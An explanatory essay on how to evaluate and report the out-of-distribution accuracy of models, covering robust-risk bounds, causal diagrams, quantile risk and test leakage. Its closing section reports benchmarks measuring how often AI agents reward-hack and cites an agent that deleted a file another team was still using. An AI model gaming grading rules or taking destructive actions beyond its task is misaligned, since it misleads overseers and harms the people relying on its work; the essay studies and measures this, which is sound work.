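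OOD accuracy is usually only partially identified. With observed agreement rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the colour classifier's OOD accuracy could be anything from 0 to 0.80, depending on how low the agreement rates go in the target domains. Without any assumption about what changes between domains, the digit classifier's OOD accuracy could be anything from 0 to 0.75. Explicit assumptions about how domains differ can raise the lower end of these ranges.

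### A linear model with shifted inputs

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work out what an evaluator can guarantee in linear regression. In domain $e$, the inputs and the outcome follow

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top} X_e + \xi .$$

Only the shift $A_e$ differs between domains. The true weights $\beta^*$ and the distribution of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ stay the same. The noise terms may be correlated, for instance because an unmeasured cause affects both the inputs and the outcome, so ordinary regression generally doesn't recover $\beta^*$. One training domain, the reference, has no shift.

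The evaluator has to state how large the shifts in the target domains may be, in the form of a matrix $M$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[A A^\top] \preceq M .$$

This means that the mean squared shift in any direction $u$ is at most $u^\top M u$. The largest mean squared error of a model with weights $\beta$, which Kostin and colleagues call its robust risk, is then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\beta) = (\beta^*-\beta)^\top(\Sigma_\eta + M)(\beta^*-\beta) + 2(\beta^*-\beta)^\top\Sigma_{\eta,\xi} + \sigma_\xi^2 ,$$

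where $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance of the input noise, $\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$ its covariance with the outcome noise, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ the variance of the outcome noise. With $M = 0$ this is the error in the reference domain, so the shifts add $(\beta^*-\beta)^\top M(\beta^*-\beta)$. Shifts in a single input do no harm if the model gives that input its true weight.

Computing the added term requires knowing $\beta^*$ in every direction in which the targets may shift, and the training domains reveal only part of it. If we compare the average product of inputs and outcome in a training domain with that in the reference domain, the noise cancels:

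$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] - \mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0] = \mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^* .$$

In a direction in which no training domain shifts, this equation places no constraint on $\beta^*$.

If the targets may shift in such a direction, the robust risk is only partially identified. Kostin and colleagues therefore take its maximum over all models that fit the training data, which they call the *worst-case robust risk*. This can be infinite unless something limits $\beta^*$, so they assume that its length is at most some constant $C$. The maximum is then

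$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma(\beta_S-\beta)^\top M_S(\beta_S-\beta) + \gamma'\big(C_\perp + \lVert\beta_\perp\rVert\big)^2 .$$

$R_0$ is the error in the reference domain. The middle term covers shifts in directions that the training domains reveal, where $\beta_S$ is the identified part of $\beta^*$ and $\gamma M_S$ is the limit on these shifts. The last term covers shifts in new directions, where $\gamma'$ is the largest mean squared shift, $\beta_\perp$ is the model's weight in those directions, and $C_\perp = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert\beta_S\rVert^2}$ is the maximum length of the unidentified part of $\beta^*$.

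### Two inputs, one of which never shifts

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent in the reference domain, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The training domains differ only in the mean of X₁. The target domains differ only in X₂, by up to two units, so the mean squared shift is at most 4. The best prediction of Y in every training domain is X₁ + X₂, with a mean squared error of 1.

When X₁ shifts, Y shifts by the same amount, so the true weight on X₁ is 1. The true weight on X₂, $b$, is unknown. It may be 1, or 0 if an unmeasured cause moves X₂ and Y together, or −1 if a stronger unmeasured cause hides a negative effect. All three cases produce the same training data.

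A model that gives X₁ its true weight and X₂ weight $w$ has error $1 + (1-w)^2$ in every training domain. In the worst target domain, its error is $1 + (1-w)^2 + 4(b-w)^2$. The table compares $w = 1$, which ordinary regression would choose, with $w = 0$, which ignores X₂.

| Weight on X₂ | Observed worst error | Worst target error if *b* = 1 | if *b* = 0 | if *b* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
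| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

An evaluator who picks the model with the lowest observed worst error will choose $w = 1$, which is right only if $b$ is greater than 3/8. So the data identify neither the worst target error nor the ranking of the models. Extrapolating from the scores would add no information, because each model has the same error in every training domain.

If the evaluator assumes that $b$ lies between −1 and 1 (equivalently, $C = \sqrt 2$), the worst-case robust risk is 17 for $w = 1$ and 6 for $w = 0$, which is the minimum over all weights. For smaller shifts, it is better to use X₂ in part. With a mean squared shift of 0.25, the best weight is 0.6. A single training domain in which the mean of X₂ moved by one unit would be enough to determine $b$, because the average of X₂Y would rise by exactly $b$.

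### A test on gene activity

Kostin and colleagues tested their method on measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 single cells, some of which had one gene suppressed. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. There were three training sets for each predicted gene, one per suppressed predictor, making 84 in total.

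In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from a suppression absent from training. At 0%, anchor regression and DRIG, two methods that protect against stronger versions of the training shifts, had the lowest errors. Once the test data included unseen suppressions, both did worse than ordinary regression. The model with the lowest worst-case robust risk did better than either, and its lead grew with the share of cells from unseen suppressions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the test cells moved further from the untreated ones, while the errors of anchor regression and DRIG rose sharply.

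The ranking here changes on real data, and an evaluator whose test domains only repeat the training shifts would miss the change. The comparison uses average errors, though, and doesn't include a minimum over domains. Kostin and colleagues also set the limit on the unidentified weights to 1.0 throughout, and anyone applying the method elsewhere would have to justify their choice of limit.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) starts from two observed domains and defines a set of unseen ones by their second moments, which are the average squares and products of the variables. The method doesn't require a linear relation between inputs and outcome or an unshifted reference domain. For a linear predictor, the largest error over the set is exactly the mean of the two observed errors plus a penalty, which grows with a parameter $\gamma$ that sets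 the size of the set. But the set extends only in directions in which the two observed domains differ, so in the two-input example no value of $\gamma$ would include a domain in which X₂ shifts.

The safest predictor under such a bound need not be the causal one. In a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, the outcome itself shifts between domains and the true causal weights are 1 and 0. As $\gamma$ grows, the weights of the safest predictor approach 0.44 and −0.92.

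### Marking what may change

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use a causal diagram instead of numerical limits on shifts. Its arrows show which variables influence which others. A mechanism is the rule, including its random part, that produces a variable from its causes. Marks on the diagram show which mechanisms may differ in any way between a source domain and the target, and the others must stay the same.

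The method looks for the largest target error the classifier could have under any set of causal models that reproduces the source data and is consistent with the diagram. If each variable has only a few possible values, a limited family of models is enough to find this maximum exactly. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the unknown mechanisms with neural networks and search for the maximum by gradient ascent.

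An artificial example shows what the diagram adds. The label Y is 1 if an odd number of its ten binary causes are 1, except that a random event reverses it 20% of the time. A variable W records whether the reversal happened, with an error rate that differs between domains. Another variable, Z, copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The table gives the errors of three classifiers.

| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
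|---|---|---|---|
| the causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| the causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Selecting by worst source error picks the classifier that uses W, since 4% is less than 5% and 20%. In the target domain it is the worst of the three, because W no longer carries any information about the reversal. (The published equations imply slightly different figures, such as 2% and 50% in place of 4% and 49%, but the same rankings.)

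The classifier that uses only the causes is perfectly stable, but its error is at least four times that of the Z classifier in every domain. Z is an effect of the label, but it is still a good predictor because the mechanism that produces it doesn't change. A rule that always chose the causal or most stable predictor would therefore also choose badly here.

The 49% is for one target. Over all the targets the diagram allows, the gradient search found a largest error of 90% for the classifier that uses W and about 5% for the one that uses Z. The published equations allow larger errors for both. If W always recorded the opposite of what happened, the W classifier would be wrong every time. If an odd number of causes were always 1 and W recorded reversals correctly, W would always differ from Y, and the Z classifier's error would be 10%. The W classifier still has the larger maximum error, but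 because the search stopped short of the maximum, its figures are estimates and don't guarantee an upper limit on either error.

### Colored MNIST with only the colouring marked

Jalaldoust and colleagues also applied the method to Colored MNIST, with source domains at agreement rates of 0.90 and 0.80. They marked only the colouring mechanism as able to differ between domains, trained a generator to produce images with a given label and colour, and searched for the colouring on which each classifier did worst.

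| Classifier | Largest target error | Lowest target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| IRM | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Trained on greyscale images | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Random guessing has an error of 0.50, so it beats ERM, group DRO and IRM. IRM's 35% is far below the 66.9% it reached in the original experiment, where the test domain had a rate of 0.1. The two IRM networks probably relied on colour to different degrees, so these bounds apply to particular trained networks and not to the methods in general.

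For this diagram, the exact bound has a simple form. Only the share of each colour within each label can change, so a classifier's accuracy on images with a given label and colour stays fixed. In the worst target, every image has whichever colour is harder for the classifier, given the label:

$$A_{\min}(f) = \sum_y P(y)\,\min_c A_{y,c}(f) .$$

Here $A_{y,c}(f)$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on images with label $y$ and colour $c$. An evaluator can measure all four accuracies in the source domains, because even at a rate of 0.90 one image in ten has a colour that doesn't match its label. With 1,000 images from each source, about 300 are mismatched, so the accuracy on them has a standard error of at most three percentage points. Extrapolating the two domain scores to a rate of 0 gave a standard error of about 14 points with the same number of images, because it used only one score per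 domain and ignored the recorded colour of each image.

The same search can help train a classifier. Jalaldoust and colleagues alternate between finding the worst target for the current classifier and retraining it on all the targets found so far. On Colored MNIST, this reached an error of about 0.25, the best possible. They point out that the comparison with ERM, group DRO and IRM isn't on equal terms, since none of those methods can use a diagram.

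### Shifts of a chosen form and size

If a mechanism is allowed to change without limit, the worst case can be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) considers a classifier that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the simulation, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the testing policy can change in any way, the worst case is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

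Thams and colleagues therefore limit the size of the change. The evaluator chooses which conditional probabilities may shift and adds a parameter to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of each. The evaluator then caps the length of the vector $\delta$ of all these parameters. For example, adding −1 to every patient's log-odds of being tested lowers the testing rates to 12% and 50%. The worst case is the largest expected error over all $\delta$ within the cap. Estimating it requires data from only one domain, as long as the relevant attributes were recorded.

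One way to estimate the error after a shift is to reweight the existing examples so that they resemble the shifted domain, but large shifts put enormous weight on a few examples. Thams and colleagues instead use a quadratic approximation,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of the expected loss at $\delta = 0$. They estimate both from the original data, and a standard algorithm then finds the largest value within the cap.

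A test of the quadratic method used artificial face photographs, so that images from any shifted domain could be generated to check the method's estimates. The classifier predicted sex from the image, and 31 conditional probabilities could shift, such as the probability that an older woman is bald. With shift size capped at 2, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and it estimated 86.3%. Searching with reweighted examples found milder shifts, under which the true accuracy was 88.9% but the estimate was 82.1%. With a cap of 8, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points.

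This worst case covers changes, up to the chosen size, in how often attributes occur together. It doesn't cover combinations of attributes that never occur in the original data, or changes in how images with the same attributes look, which a new camera might cause. Thams and colleagues warn that the result will be too optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important real ones.

As with extrapolation from scores, the ranking depends much less on the cap than the value does. For example, if a Colored MNIST domain has an agreement rate of 0.85 and the log-odds of agreement can change by up to $\lambda$ in either direction, the digit classifier's accuracy is 0.75 for every such change.

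| Cap λ | Colour classifier's worst accuracy | Higher worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | colour |
| 1 | 0.68 | digits |
| 2 | 0.43 | digits |
| 4 | 0.09 | digits |

Any cap above about 0.64 ranks the digit classifier first.

### The price of the assumptions

A bound of this kind is guaranteed to hold only if the assumed diagram or set of shifts is correct. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the error after a shift by the training error plus the size of the shift multiplied by a measure of the model's sensitivity. It also gives small counterexamples in which an assumption fails and so does the bound. The guarantee of 0.75 for the digit classifier can fail in the same way. If 40% of the labels in a new domain are wrong instead of 25%, the classifier's accuracy there is 0.60, although the diagram ruled this out.

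Source data can refute some diagrams. Suppose a diagram has no mark on the labelling mechanism for either of two sources. If the digit classifier scores 0.75 in one and 0.60 in the other, with plenty of images from each, the diagram is wrong. But even if the sources match, the target may still differ from them. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits a narrow class of problems, because causal diagrams are hard to draw for images or text. Colored MNIST is an exception because its designers added the colour in a separate, known step.

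Weaker assumptions are more likely to hold, but they guarantee less. If every mechanism in a diagram may change, the bound allows a target domain in which the classifier gets every case wrong. In the two-input regression, the lowest error that can be guaranteed is infinite if $b$ has no limit, and 6 if $b$ lies between −1 and 1. If the evaluator also knows that $b$ isn't negative, the guaranteed error falls to 2.25, with a weight of 0.5 on X₂.

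Defenders of these methods can answer that evaluators who rely on the observed minimum also make assumptions, which are stronger and unstated. Without assumptions, the observed minimum guarantees accuracy only on mixtures of the observed domains. An evaluator who reports 0.80 as the colour classifier's OOD accuracy assumes that no target domain has an agreement rate below 0.80. Preferring this classifier to the digit classifier because of that score means assuming that no rate falls below 0.75. Both assumptions exclude domains that the diagram for Colored MNIST allows, and a reader who sees only the score cannot dispute them.

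This answer doesn't apply to an evaluator who uses the observed minimum only as an upper bound on OOD accuracy, because that bound requires no assumption about unseen domains. But the evaluator can't tell from upper bounds of 0.80 and 0.75 which of the two classifiers has the higher OOD accuracy.

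## What should evaluators report?

Much of the confusion over worst-domain accuracy comes from using one number to answer several questions. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding what the number is for before scoring any model, then collecting the domains that purpose requires.

### State the target before scoring

If the target is every conceivable domain, evaluators can report the observed worst accuracy only as an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires an explicit assumption, such as a causal diagram.

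The target may be a named set of domains, such as the 12 hospitals that one health authority runs. The evaluator can then test the model in all 12, and the lowest accuracy is the OOD accuracy, apart from sampling noise. If data from three of the hospitals are missing, labelled images from those three are more useful than any formula applied to the other nine.

The target is often a large population, such as all the hospitals in a country, from which the evaluator can draw a sample. A random sample of hospitals can't establish the model's lowest accuracy across all of them, but it can show how well the model does in *most* of them.

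### Quantile risk

Eastwood and colleagues made this more modest target precise in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022). Let $Q$ be the distribution from which the domains come. For a chosen share $\alpha$, the quantile risk of a model $f$ is the smallest error level that the model stays within in at least that share of domains:

$$R_\alpha(f) = \min\{\,t : \Pr_{e\sim Q}[R_e(f)\le t]\ge \alpha\,\}.$$

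With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is the error in the median domain. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches the worst-case error among domains that have some chance of occurring.

The choice of $\alpha$ can determine which model ranks first. Suppose 95% of Colored MNIST domains have agreement rates spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90, and the other 5% have a rate of 0.10.

| Target | Colour classifier's error | Digit classifier's error | Better |
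|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over domains | 0.19 | 0.25 | colour |
| 90% quantile | 0.19 | 0.25 | colour |
| 99% quantile | 0.90 | 0.25 | digits |
| Worst domain | 0.90 | 0.25 | digits |

Someone who can accept failure in one domain out of ten should use the colour classifier here. Whether that failure is acceptable depends on its consequences, and the evaluator should decide this before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to find an $\alpha$ that favours either model.

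Eastwood and colleagues also train models for a high quantile. With only a few training domains, the 95% quantile of the observed errors is the largest error, so they fit a smooth distribution to the errors and take the quantile from that. They prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds the causal predictor as $\alpha$ approaches 1. They also report that it outperformed leading methods on data from *WILDS* and DomainBed. In his thesis, Robey, one of the researchers, includes tests on Colored MNIST, the wildlife cameras and the molecules.

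However, fitting a smooth curve to the errors can't replace missing domains. The colour classifier's errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A normal distribution with these values has a 95% quantile of 0.23 and a 99% quantile of 0.27, so the digit classifier's error of 0.25 is worse than the first and better than the second. Three errors are too few to show whether the normal distribution is accurate that far into the tail.

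Without a curve, the confidence formula from earlier gives the number of randomly drawn domains needed to support a claim. An evaluator needs 29 domains to say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of domains are no worse than the worst one observed. With four domains, the evaluator can say this about only 47% of domains at the same confidence. A "95% quantile" reported from four domains therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

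### Keep the test domains clean

Test domains are no longer new to the model if its pretraining data included similar examples, or if someone used the test-domain scores to choose its settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measures both kinds of leakage.

The researchers studied the first by adapting a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to benchmark data in two ways. They retrained either only the last layer, which keeps all the features learned from ImageNet, or the whole network. Retraining the whole network makes more use of the new data, and we would normally expect it to work better.

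| Test domain | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| VLCS, VOC2007 | 77.2% | 73.5% |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 58.1% | 66.3% |
| Office-Home, mean of four | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Retraining the whole network gained 31 points on sketches but nothing on photographs, so most of the accuracy on photographs probably came from ImageNet rather than the training domains. The last-layer method generally did relatively better on domains whose images were more like ImageNet's. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers used networks pretrained on images without labels. With one such network, it scored 43.4% on Office-Home, compared with 57.3% for full retraining.

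These results are clearer evidence of dependence on pretraining than of a leak. The paper mentions another possible explanation, which is that retraining a whole network can damage features that were already good. A hospital that wants to know whether a finished model works also has no reason to discard useful pretraining. The leak matters when the evaluator is comparing training methods, or when the target domains are less like the pretraining data than the test domains are.

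The VLCS scores also contain a ranking reversal on ordinary photographs. The last-layer method has the higher minimum on VOC2007 and Caltech101 (77.2% against 73.5%) but the lower minimum over all four collections (58.1% against 66.3%). This pair of domains was hand-picked, and each score comes from a network trained on a different set of three collections, so the example can't show how common such reversals are.

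Evaluators can report accuracy separately for test images that pretraining covered well and those it covered poorly. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) split the test images this way. Their networks had learned from images paired with text, so one can measure how closely an image matches the name of its class before any further training. Recent methods did very well on images with a close match, but every method they evaluated struggled on the rest. Mislabelled images also match their labels badly, so evaluators need to check the labels in the poorly matched group before reporting the two results.

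The other leak comes from tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* took two benchmarks with six domains each, trained on three domains and tested on the other three. It compared the accuracy of settings chosen on held-out training data with that of settings chosen on the test domains, and counted the difference as leakage. On NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by background, leakage was smaller when a single choice of settings had to serve all three test domains than when settings were chosen for each domain separately, because settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit three. It fell from 1.26 points to 0.72 on the grass, outdoor and water images, and from 0.49 to 0.10 on the other three domains.

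They therefore recommend scoring each trained model on several test domains. This also helps anyone who reports a minimum, because the scores being compared all belong to one model. In leave-one-domain-out evaluation, each score comes from a different model, and the lowest belongs to one that nobody will deploy. However, testing on several domains leaves fewer for training.

The ranking of ten methods changed when models used the new pretraining and, on the two larger benchmarks, were each tested on two domains. RSC rose from seventh under the old protocol to second. Fishr fell from third to eighth with one network and to sixth with another. But the methods ranked fifth to tenth with the first network are within one percentage point of each other, so some of the movement may be noise. The rankings also use average accuracy, which can change without a change in worst-domain accuracy.

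Evaluators should report what is known about the contents of the pretraining data, how many settings the researchers tried, and whether the researchers saw any test scores before choosing one.

### Add a domain that should break the shortcut

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a rare problem that someone already suspects. If 2% of hospitals use a stain that a detector handles badly, an evaluator must sample 149 hospitals at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An evaluator who suspects the stain can go directly to a hospital that uses it.

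A single domain of this kind can be more useful than many that resemble each other, because it separates models that the others cannot. The domain at 0.10 did this for the colour and digit classifiers.

To find such a domain, the evaluator can list what all the observed domains have in common and look for a case where it doesn't hold. For the cow classifier, that means cows on sand and camels on grass. Sometimes the images already exist. For instance, the mismatched images in any Colored MNIST domain together form a test domain with a rate of 0. If they don't exist, an image generator may be able to make them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol* points to Spawrious, a dataset made entirely of generated images, as a cheap way to build new domains. But generated images may have peculiarities, and a model that fails on them might do well on real photographs.

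Accuracy on a deliberately chosen domain can lower the upper bound on OOD accuracy only if that domain belongs to the target set. If a detector will never see an inverted slide, its errors on inverted slides shouldn't count against it in a comparison. The evaluator should list the chosen domain separately, because it can't count as a random draw in the confidence formula. A model that passes on this domain may still rely on shortcuts that nobody thought to test.

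### Use unlabelled images to decide where to label

Evaluators often have images from a new domain before anyone has labelled them, and performance prediction tries to estimate a model's accuracy from these images. The simplest method averages the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answers. Others examine how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many of these methods on the same models and shifted datasets. The methods fail where strong spurious correlations define the groups, which is the situation that produces ranking reversals.

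Colored MNIST shows why a classifier's confidence can be a poor estimate of its accuracy in a new domain. A classifier that uses only colour is trained on equal amounts of data from two domains, where colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time. It is right 85% of the time in training, so it will learn to be 85% confident in every answer. In a new domain where colour matches the label 10% of the time, the images are still red or green, so the classifier is still 85% confident, but its accuracy is 10%.

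Comparing the predictions of two different models reveals more and requires no labels. The colour classifier and the digit classifier give the same answer on $0.25 + 0.5a$ of the images in a domain with agreement rate $a$. That is 67.5% of the training images but 30% of the images in the new domain.

Agreement on 30% of the images doesn't show which classifier has failed. If the two classifiers' mistakes are independent, the digit classifier could still be 75% accurate and the colour classifier 10%, or the colour classifier could still be 85% accurate and the digit classifier about 21%. Without any assumptions, we can conclude only that at least one classifier is at most 65% accurate, because two classifiers that agree on 30% of the images in a two-class problem can't have accuracies that add up to more than 130%.

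Unlabelled images are therefore most useful for deciding which domains need labelled images. A sudden drop in agreement on one domain is a good reason to label a few hundred images from it. The evaluator should not enter a predicted accuracy of 85% in the table as a measured score, even if the prediction is steady.

### A complete report on six hospitals

Suppose an evaluator has to compare the accuracy of two finished tumour detectors, A and B, across all hospitals in a country. The evaluator draws five hospitals at random from the national list and adds a sixth because it uses a stain that none of the training hospitals used. None of the six supplied data for training or tuning. The 95% intervals below for each accuracy are calculated with Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual one.

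| Hospital | Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random | 400 | 93% (90–95) | 86% (82–89) |
| 2, random | 400 | 92% (89–94) | 87% (83–90) |
| 3, random | 400 | 91% (88–93) | 85% (81–88) |
| 4, random | 50 | 88% (76–94) | 84% (71–92) |
| 5, random | 400 | 94% (91–96) | 88% (84–91) |
| 6, chosen for its stain | 400 | 70% (65–74) | 83% (79–86) |

Of the random five, Hospital 4 has the lowest score for both models, but it also has the fewest images, and small samples tend to lower the minimum. The evaluator should label more images there before drawing conclusions from the 88% and the 84%. If that isn't possible, the reader can at least see from the interval how uncertain the scores are.

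The summary figures permit different conclusions.

| Figure | A | B | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the random five | 91.6% | 86.0% | A is better in the average hospital |
| Lowest of the random five | 88% | 84% | A reference point for the next row |
| Share of hospitals that could be worse than that lowest accuracy | up to 45% | up to 45% | Very little about the other hospitals |
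| Lowest of all six | 70% | 83% | A ceiling on OOD accuracy, and a floor for mixtures of the six |

The result in the first row is fairly reliable. Model A leads by 4 to 7 points in each of the five randomly chosen hospitals, and a 95% interval for its average lead is 4.2 to 7.0 points, if the differences between hospitals are roughly normally distributed.

The third row applies the confidence formula to five domains, because the sixth wasn't drawn at random. It covers one model chosen in advance. If an evaluator uses these scores to pick between the two models, the limit rises to 52%. The row also treats the lowest accuracy as exact, although hospital 4's accuracy clearly isn't.

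The last row shows that A's OOD accuracy is at most about 70%, or 74% allowing for sampling noise, and B's is at most 83%, or 86% with the same allowance. B therefore looks like the safer choice, but the scores don't prove that its OOD accuracy is higher, because its accuracy at an untested hospital might be lower than A's worst.

Which model to buy depends on how common the new stain is. Model A is 5.6 points more accurate in the ordinary hospitals and 13 points less accurate with the new stain, so it has the higher mean unless more than 30% of hospitals use that stain. None of the five random hospitals used it, but by the same formula the share could still be as high as 45%. A telephone survey of hospitals would establish the share more cheaply than further slides would. If the buyer can't accept accuracy as low as 70% in any hospital, A is ruled out and the survey is unnecessary.

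Evaluators can add an influence-function index, a worst+gap score or a causal bound to these tables, as long as they state the assumption behind each number next to it. None of these should replace the individual scores, because readers can't recover those from a summary.

### Twenty-five scenarios for AI agents

The same reporting problem arises in tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking. Gray Swan (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or a grading rule without completing the intended task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team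 was still using.

Evaluators can treat each scenario as a domain and the share of runs in which the agent cheats as that domain's error. The published headline score is the mean error over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has 8.0%.

The mean cheating rate over a known number of scenarios limits how high or low the worst scenario's rate can be. With 25 scenarios, the worst rate is at least the mean and at most 25 times the mean, which it reaches if all the cheating happens in one scenario.

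| Model | Mean cheating rate | Possible rate in its worst observed scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.8% to about 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 4.1% to 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 8.0% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62.8% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's worst observed scenario must therefore be better than Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The means don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon has the better worst scenario. Claude Fable 5.2 might cheat every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, while Gemini 4 Neon cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. Faisal reports that the company also publishes results for each model and environment, so a reader can look up the worst environment. It would be better to print that environment's result next to the mean.

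Evaluators have good reasons to report the mean as well. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's argument that agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so small rates add up. If an agent had 20 such chances a day, spread over scenarios like these, a rate of 0.8% would lead to about one act of cheating every six days, and a rate of 4.1% to nearly one a day.

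The company also argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. That argument concerns scenarios outside the test. Even if the 25 test scenarios had been a random sample of everything an agent will meet, up to 11% of scenarios could be worse than the worst observed, at 95% confidence. A buyer who picks one of the 20 tested models by its worst scenario would have to allow for up to 21% of scenarios being worse than that one.

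These figures are again too favourable. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and two scenarios in the same environment may well fail together. If the environments are the independent units, the limit for a single model is 24%. The repeated runs don't help with this, and there are too few of them to reliably catch occasional cheating. An agent that cheats one time in ten has a 59% chance of showing no cheating in five runs. The mean is uncertain too. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the interval is 1.2% to 7.8%.

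More importantly, Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random, so formulas for random draws don't apply. Like the hospital chosen for its stain, the scenarios can reveal a weakness but not how common it is. The company keeps the test items private, which protects them from ending up in training data.

A second set of scenarios shows roughly how much the choice of scenarios matters. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time in CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is the lowest rate in CheatBench, and the next lowest is Muse Spark 1.3's 39%. In the first test, four OpenAI models rank ahead of Opus 5.5. The two tests may not cover the same models or count the same acts as cheating, so this isn't clear evidence that the ranking reversed. But both tests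 are meant to measure cheating, and Opus 5.5's rate in CheatBench is nearly three times its rate in the first test and outside that test's interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The interval describes uncertainty within the first test, so a buyer whose tasks resemble neither test can't use it as a range for how often the agent will cheat at work.
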